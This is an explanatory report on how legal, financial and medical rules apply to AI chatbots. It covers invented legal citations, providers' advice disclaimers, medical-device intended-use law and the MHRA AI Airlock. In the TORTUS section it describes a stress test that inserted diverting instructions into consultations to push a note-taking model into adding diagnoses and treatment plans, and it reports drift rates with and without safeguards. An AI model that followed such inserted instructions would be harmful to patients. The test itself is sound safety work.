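Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* says that all the market leaders were missing from the report. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published. The published scores may therefore make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. They also can't show whether LexisNexis and Westlaw have fixed the faults found in 2024, and Vals AI graded answers differently from the Stanford team.

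### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, they submitted copies of some, which ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

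Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy from October 12, 2026. Of 1,492 US cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The British barrister Matthew Lee found a larger gap in the 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents he collected in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). He provisionally attributes 64% to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers; the rest are mixed or unclear.

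Courts often don't find out which tool produced the false material. The table shows Vaquill's count for the 587 US cases involving lawyers. Some cases involve more than one named tool.

| Tool recorded | Cases |
|---|---|
| None identified | 466 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | About 57 |
| Products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw and Lexis | Roughly 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
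| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

In one of these cases, *Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, the assistant that was said not to make up facts. The federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. The count may also be falling because the remaining errors are harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. A judge can find out that a case doesn't exist with one search, but has to read a real case to find out that a lawyer has misdescribed it.

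### Why the count is not an error rate

An error rate would require two numbers that nobody has:

*error rate = AI-assisted filings with invented material ÷ all AI-assisted filings*

Charlotin's count leaves out false citations that courts missed or didn't discuss. The total number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown, because courts don't record all of them. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space (2026) similarly describes an earlier total of 719 as tiny relative to the volume of US litigation, but argues that undetected cases make the problem dangerous.

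The breakdowns don't give rates either. People without lawyers may account for most US cases because they make more mistakes, more of them use AI, or judges check their filings more closely. ChatGPT may be the tool named most often simply because so many people use it.

### What the terms say about legal advice

OpenAI's rule on tailored advice covers law as well as medicine. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government in November 2025 saw its wording mainly as a way to shift liability. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said OpenAI wanted to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible.

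Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, explained that this could help OpenAI because a client who sues for malpractice generally needs some kind of agreement in which the other side promised legal advice, and OpenAI's terms suggest it made no such promise. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, was less sure that the wording would work as a defence. He thought OpenAI might even sue users for breaking its terms if they accused it of malpractice. That threat looks weaker now that OpenAI directs the rule at people who build or offer tools, not at a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own eviction.

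Roberts expected the policy to hurt people without lawyers most, because they would still ask ChatGPT for legal advice. Judging by the court databases, many of them do use AI, but the databases record only people whose mistakes a judge noticed. A tenant who used a chatbot to understand her lease, or who checked every citation before filing, wouldn't appear.

A disclaimer may also matter less than what the product does. LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, tells customers in the first line of its terms that it is not a law firm. But when South Carolina's highest court decided in 2014 that the company wasn't practising law, it reasoned that LegalZoom only helped customers fill in forms with their own information. A chatbot that decides which clauses a contract needs does considerably more than that.

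### Financial products and financial advice

OpenAI similarly states in its service terms that ChatGPT for Financial Services and its financial plugins are for "informational purposes only" and that the company doesn't provide financial or investment advice through them. It warns that data and output may be wrong or out of date, and makes users responsible for their decisions.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), published on September 10, describes a version of ChatGPT for professionals, designed with the banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore. According to Fortune (2026), an institution needs an enterprise account and OpenAI's approval to use it. Bankers can combine company accounts, news and market data with sources their firm already pays for, and turn the results into valuation models, research notes and client presentations. They can also trace figures to their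 source passages. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on the firm's data. Firms can set up separate workspaces to keep confidential information from reaching the wrong teams.

The terms suit this product better than the medical exclusion suits ChatGPT's health features, because a banker can check a valuation before showing it to a client. But OpenAI also tells users to consult "a qualified financial advisor where appropriate", which makes little sense when the user is a financial firm such as Morgan Stanley.

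OpenAI has a separate feature for consumers, who need more protection. In May 2026 it began letting US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan connect accounts from more than 12,000 financial institutions. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but can't move money. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's claim that more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about subjects such as budgeting and investments. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI promises answers that reflect a user's "real financial context", but says the feature doesn't replace professional advice.

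Suppose a user has $5,000 in savings earning 4% a year and owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22%. He asks ChatGPT, which has access to both balances, whether he should pay off the card. It can calculate that the interest on the debt is about $900 a year more than the interest on his savings. It should also ask whether paying off the card would leave him any money for an emergency. Its suggestion will be based on his own accounts and circumstances, and he will probably regard it as financial advice.

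## How regulators treat use beyond the stated purpose

Users may treat a chatbot's answer as professional advice regardless of the developer's terms. Medical device regulators start from the purpose the developer intends, so the way a company describes its product can affect whether they review it. In 2025 and 2026 the British regulator worked with two companies whose products are close to the legal boundary for medical devices to examine how well this approach suits generative AI.

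### How software becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. If two companies sold the same program for analysing photographs but only one offered it for detecting skin cancer, only that company would clearly be selling a medical device.

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can establish what use a company intends for its product. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the main sources of evidence: the company's statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Advertising and remarks by the company's representatives count. The rule's last sentence, in FindLaw's *Meaning of intended uses*, refers to "the totality of the evidence", so a disclaimer alone can't settle the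 question.

If a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, the FDA may also treat that knowledge as evidence that the company intends the use, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. But if the FDA has authorised a device or exempted it from prior notification, the agency can't conclude that the maker intends a new use solely because the maker knows that health care providers use the device that way. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a pro-business legal group, notes that the FDA may still weigh such knowledge together with other evidence.

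This exception protects a company that learns doctors are also using its authorised heart monitor for another condition. It would do little to protect the developer of a chatbot that the FDA has never authorised and that patients use on their own.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material, and in its clinical evaluation. Unlike the US rule, this definition doesn't mention the manufacturer's knowledge of other uses. Britain's rules derive from older EU directives, and promotional material counts there too, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* by the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

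Suppose a chatbot's terms exclude diagnosis, but its website invites people to upload blood test results for an explanation. In the United States, the FDA could cite the invitation, the upload feature and anything the company has published about how people use the chatbot as evidence of its intended use. OpenAI, for example, publishes the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health. In the EU, the website is promotional material, so the company couldn't rely on its terms alone.

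Under either system, a regulator would have to look at the chatbot's answers and not only the invitation, because explaining a test result isn't always diagnosis. A chatbot that explains what haemoglobin does and points out that the user's value is below the normal range is doing much the same as a leaflet. But if it tells her that she has iron deficiency anaemia and should take supplements, the answer is hard to describe as anything but diagnosis and treatment advice.

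### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and officials test how existing rules fit new products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products selected from 51 applications. Two of them, from TORTUS AI and Numan, were test cases for the scope of a product's intended purpose.

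On February 5, 2026, the MHRA held a workshop on both products. Participants included officials from the MHRA and the National Health Service (NHS), clinicians, academics, AI specialists, patient representatives and the two companies. The PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, helped run the workshop and led the drafting of the report. The MHRA published the findings but says they are not its policy, and the workshop didn't produce a formal ruling on either product.

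Numan provides health care online, including a weight-loss programme with medication. Patients in the programme can talk to Nu, a chatbot that coaches them on diet, exercise and habits. Numan regards Nu as a wellness tool and wanted to know which new features would make it a medical device. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), in which the companies describe their own projects, sets out four versions of Nu that Numan prepared for discussion.

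| Version | What Nu would use | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clinical or structured personal data | Easiest to accept as wellness |
| 2 | Diet, sleep, activity or weight data | Personalisation alone didn't settle the question |
| 3 | Blood test results that a clinician has reviewed | Much closer to a medical purpose |
| 4 | Blood tests plus a memory of the user's history | Concern that this might amount to monitoring |

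Numan had built a prototype of the fourth version with invented patient data, but technical problems prevented a live demonstration. The participants judged descriptions and sample answers instead.

They didn't agree on an exact boundary. They thought a chatbot that tells someone "You have this disease" is probably a medical device, but were more relaxed about "You may have this disease", because it leaves the decision to the user. A developer shouldn't rely on that distinction, because the MHRA explains in the same document that when a device is meant for lay people, even an indicative diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis", which affects how strictly the device is regulated.

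The participants also changed their approach during the day. They treated disclaimers as a useful sign of a product's purpose when discussing wording in general, but paid much more attention to what the product did when considering complete products. The MHRA now recommends that companies support their case with example answers and typical user journeys, and regularly review how features work together. Blood test results, a long memory and personal advice might each seem low-risk, but a product that combines them can look much like a service for managing a disease.

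### How TORTUS measured drift

TORTUS, made by the company of the same name, transcribes medical consultations and uses a language model to draft notes and letters. A clinician has to review each draft before it goes into the patient's record. The company registered TORTUS as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, without an outside assessment. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort*, the product could fall into Class IIa if it moved from documentation into diagnosis or decision support.

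The company defined drift as unsupported content that could influence a medical decision. Its software split each note into short pieces and looked for evidence of each piece in the consultation. It then asked another language model, GPT-5.2, whether the unsupported pieces could lead to a new or different diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect the patient's care in some other way. If the answer to any of these questions was yes, the whole note counted as drifting.

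The company ran the test on simulated and real consultations. In the simulated set, it inserted text meant to divert the model from its task, such as a request to add the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. It processed the real consultations in the background, so the test didn't change the notes clinicians received.

The company also tested two safeguards. The Shell checks a draft against the consultation and removes or corrects unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens any extra text the clinician types in. The table shows the percentage of notes with drift.

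| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 39 |
| Context Guardrail only | 42 | 30 |
| The Shell only | 13 | 17 |
| Both | 10 | 20 |

The Shell clearly helped in both settings. The Context Guardrail had no statistically significant effect on the real consultations, probably because clinicians rarely type the instructions it is designed to stop.

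The 39% figure doesn't mean that TORTUS acted as a diagnostic tool in 39% of real notes. Only 2.9% of the text in an average note was flagged, and much of what the test counts as drift is ordinary error. In one example, the model invented a statement that a patient's desk job had involved no exposure to asbestos. This could lead a doctor to overlook a lung disease, but a careless typist could make the same mistake without acting as a diagnostician. TORTUS AI notes that a device's class depends on its intended purpose rather than on its failures.

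The results still matter for patients. If 20% of notes contain a consequential invention even with both safeguards on, a doctor who approves 30 notes a day has to catch the inventions in about six. The exact rate is uncertain because a language model judged the notes, and another Airlock project found that a language model isn't sufficient as the only judge. One of the company's figures must also be wrong, because with both safeguards on it reports drift of the "other" type in 12% of simulated notes but drift of any type in only 10%.

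### Who has to notice the drift

The workshop participants thought manufacturers should be mainly responsible for detecting drift. They wanted companies to monitor the model, its instructions and the clinical results, and to read customer reviews for signs of unintended use. Patients may not know what a product was tested for, so they suggested that clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors".

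Clinicians can catch an AI tool's mistakes only for patients they see. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who then stays at home, no doctor will notice the mistake until later, if at all. Clinicians who use TORTUS see every note, but participants expected them to check less carefully as they came to trust it.

The MHRA recommends treating intended purpose as a duty lasting the product's whole life rather than a declaration made when it goes on sale. But Class I manufacturers certify their own devices, and no outside body routinely checks how they monitor them. Device law places no monitoring duties on the makers of products that aren't devices. The rules are therefore weakest for a product like Nu, whose maker says it has no medical purpose, even though that maker most needs to notice if the product acquires one.

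Participants proposed a system for reporting products that people use outside their stated purpose. They also suggested that companies publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why a product isn't a device and how they prevent it from becoming one. The MHRA couldn't enforce such a statement, because it has no authority over products that aren't devices. For now, it mainly plans to write clearer guidance. According to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Airlock will receive £1.2 million a year until 2029, partly for this work.

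### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA discussed the same problem with outside advisers in November 2024. Its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), a discussion paper rather than official guidance, gives an example much like TORTUS. A tool meant to summarise a consultation might invent a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. The FDA acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell where a product's intended use ends.

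The FDA says developers usually don't intend general-purpose models to be medical devices. But if a company uses one in a product with a medical purpose, the product may need review, and the company is responsible for its safety even if it knows little about how the model was trained. This division of responsibility helps explain why Google's terms for MedGemma forbid any use that could make Google the "manufacturer".

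According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), the committee wanted companies to give the FDA much more detail about intended use, including specific use cases, the role of human reviewers, limits on inputs and outputs, and known ways the product can fail. Members suggested that a model card could hold some of this information. A model card submitted with an application would have more force than one published voluntarily, because the FDA could compare it with test results before allowing the product to be sold.

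In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the Cures Act exemption for software that supports clinicians' decisions. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that exempt software may offer options but may not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. Hardian Health thinks an open-ended chatbot could fail this test, because nothing stops a doctor from asking it for a single diagnosis.

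The FDA also dropped an explicit condition that exempt software must not support time-critical decisions. But the law firm Katten, in its *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, still expects the FDA to oversee software that issues time-critical directives.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA changed its policies. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the new guidance on clinicians' software and wellness products as a significant shift. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the FDA kept many of its policies on clinicians' software and did not fundamentally move towards deregulation. For patients' chatbots, it matters more that the guidance on clinicians' software doesn't replace the FDA's policies on software that advises patients or caregivers, as McDermott's *FDA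 loosens the reins* points out.

The FDA updated its guidance on general wellness products on the same day. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* says the guidance covers both software that isn't a device and low-risk devices that the FDA chooses not to regulate actively. The table combines this approach with examples from the 2024 paper and the exemption for clinicians' software.

| Product | Likely treatment | Reason |
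|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Usually not a device | Its developer doesn't intend a specific medical use |
| Coach for healthy habits | Usually not a device | Its purpose is unrelated to disease |
| Training tool for clinicians | Usually not a device | It teaches rather than treats |
| Reminder or tracking tool for people with a chronic disease | Possibly a device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Low risk |
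| Clinical assistant that offers options and shows their basis | Exempt if it meets all the conditions | A professional can check the advice |
| Chatbot that gives patients a personal diagnosis or treatment recommendation | A device that the FDA intends to regulate | A mistake could harm the patient |

ChatGPT's health features don't fit fully into any one row of the table. The exemption for clinical assistants doesn't apply when the user is a patient. The wellness category can cover advice on sleep or exercise, but is unlikely to cover an explanation of worsening kidney test results. OpenAI can argue that such explanations are only information, but some are close to what the last row describes.

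### State laws on how AI presents itself

Some US states regulate how AI products are presented or which services they provide, so a company can't avoid these laws just by saying its product isn't for diagnosis. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* summarises several such laws. Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 489 has barred companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms that falsely suggest the AI holds a health care licence. An official can check a chatbot's name and description without testing its medical knowledge, which should make this law easier to enforce than a rule about intended use.

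A custom chatbot called DoctorGPT, like the one Gizmodo found in OpenAI's store, could violate this law even if all its answers were correct. The law may not stop dangerous advice from a chatbot whose name doesn't suggest it is a doctor. It usefully protects people from trusting a machine because they think it is a doctor, but many people trust ChatGPT even though they know it isn't one.

Since January 2025, another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, has required AI-generated messages that give patients clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human provider. Messages that a licensed professional has read and approved are exempt. A nurse could therefore approve AI-drafted dosing instructions and send them without a disclaimer, although OpenAI's healthcare addendum is stricter on this point.

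Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in effect since 2025, prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it. Without a clinician's oversight, a chatbot may not conduct therapeutic conversations, make its own treatment recommendations or write therapy plans. Nevada and Utah have also banned or strictly regulated AI therapy.

Illinois does not rely on the developer's stated purpose, but it must still distinguish therapy from other conversation. A chatbot that offers a six-week programme for depression is easy to classify, but it is harder to say when a general-purpose chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce has started to provide therapy, particularly if the person returns every evening and the chatbot remembers what they said.

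### Do disclaimers let companies avoid oversight?

Critics of the present system argue that companies can benefit from medical use while disclaiming it. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC describes the rapid deployment of AI as largely unregulated. It complains that companies deploy AI for medical uses without FDA approval and that chatbots offer people purported medical advice. EPIC wants the US government to strengthen protections for patients before promoting wider use.

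The Airlock supports part of this criticism. Participants thought disclaimers were insufficient if a product encouraged people to rely on its medical interpretation, and TORTUS AI suggests that classifying its kind of software by intended purpose alone may not be enough. Neither shows that companies write disclaimers to escape regulation. A company may also add one because its product isn't suitable for diagnosis, though the effect on a patient who never reads it is the same.

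The main objection to stricter rules is that they could deprive people of useful information. A manufacturer normally has to define what a device does and test it for that purpose, but the FDA's 2024 paper acknowledges that nobody can test a generative model on every question people might ask it. If regulators required approval for all medical answers, developers might block all health questions, including harmless ones about how a medicine works. People who can't easily see a doctor would probably lose the most.

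Some workshop participants strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would turn to regulated products. They had noticed that a company that adds strict guardrails may lose users to a general-purpose chatbot without them. The problem is real, but makers of regulated products also stand to gain customers from such a ban. No one at the workshop tested whether patients would switch or go without advice.

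Regulators could instead focus on features that companies build and advertise for interpreting a person's own medical data. A company that connects hospital records to a chatbot does so deliberately and can test the feature with realistic records before release. General explanations of diseases and medicines could stay outside device law. Courts would still handle cases where a company's product harms someone, since the product liability law in the Winters case covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

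For products just outside device law, workshop participants suggested a lighter system that would show who is responsible for a product and how people are meant to use it, without requiring the full quality controls that device makers need. This would cost companies much less than device approval, but it would do little to detect use beyond the stated purpose unless companies also had to report what people use the product for.
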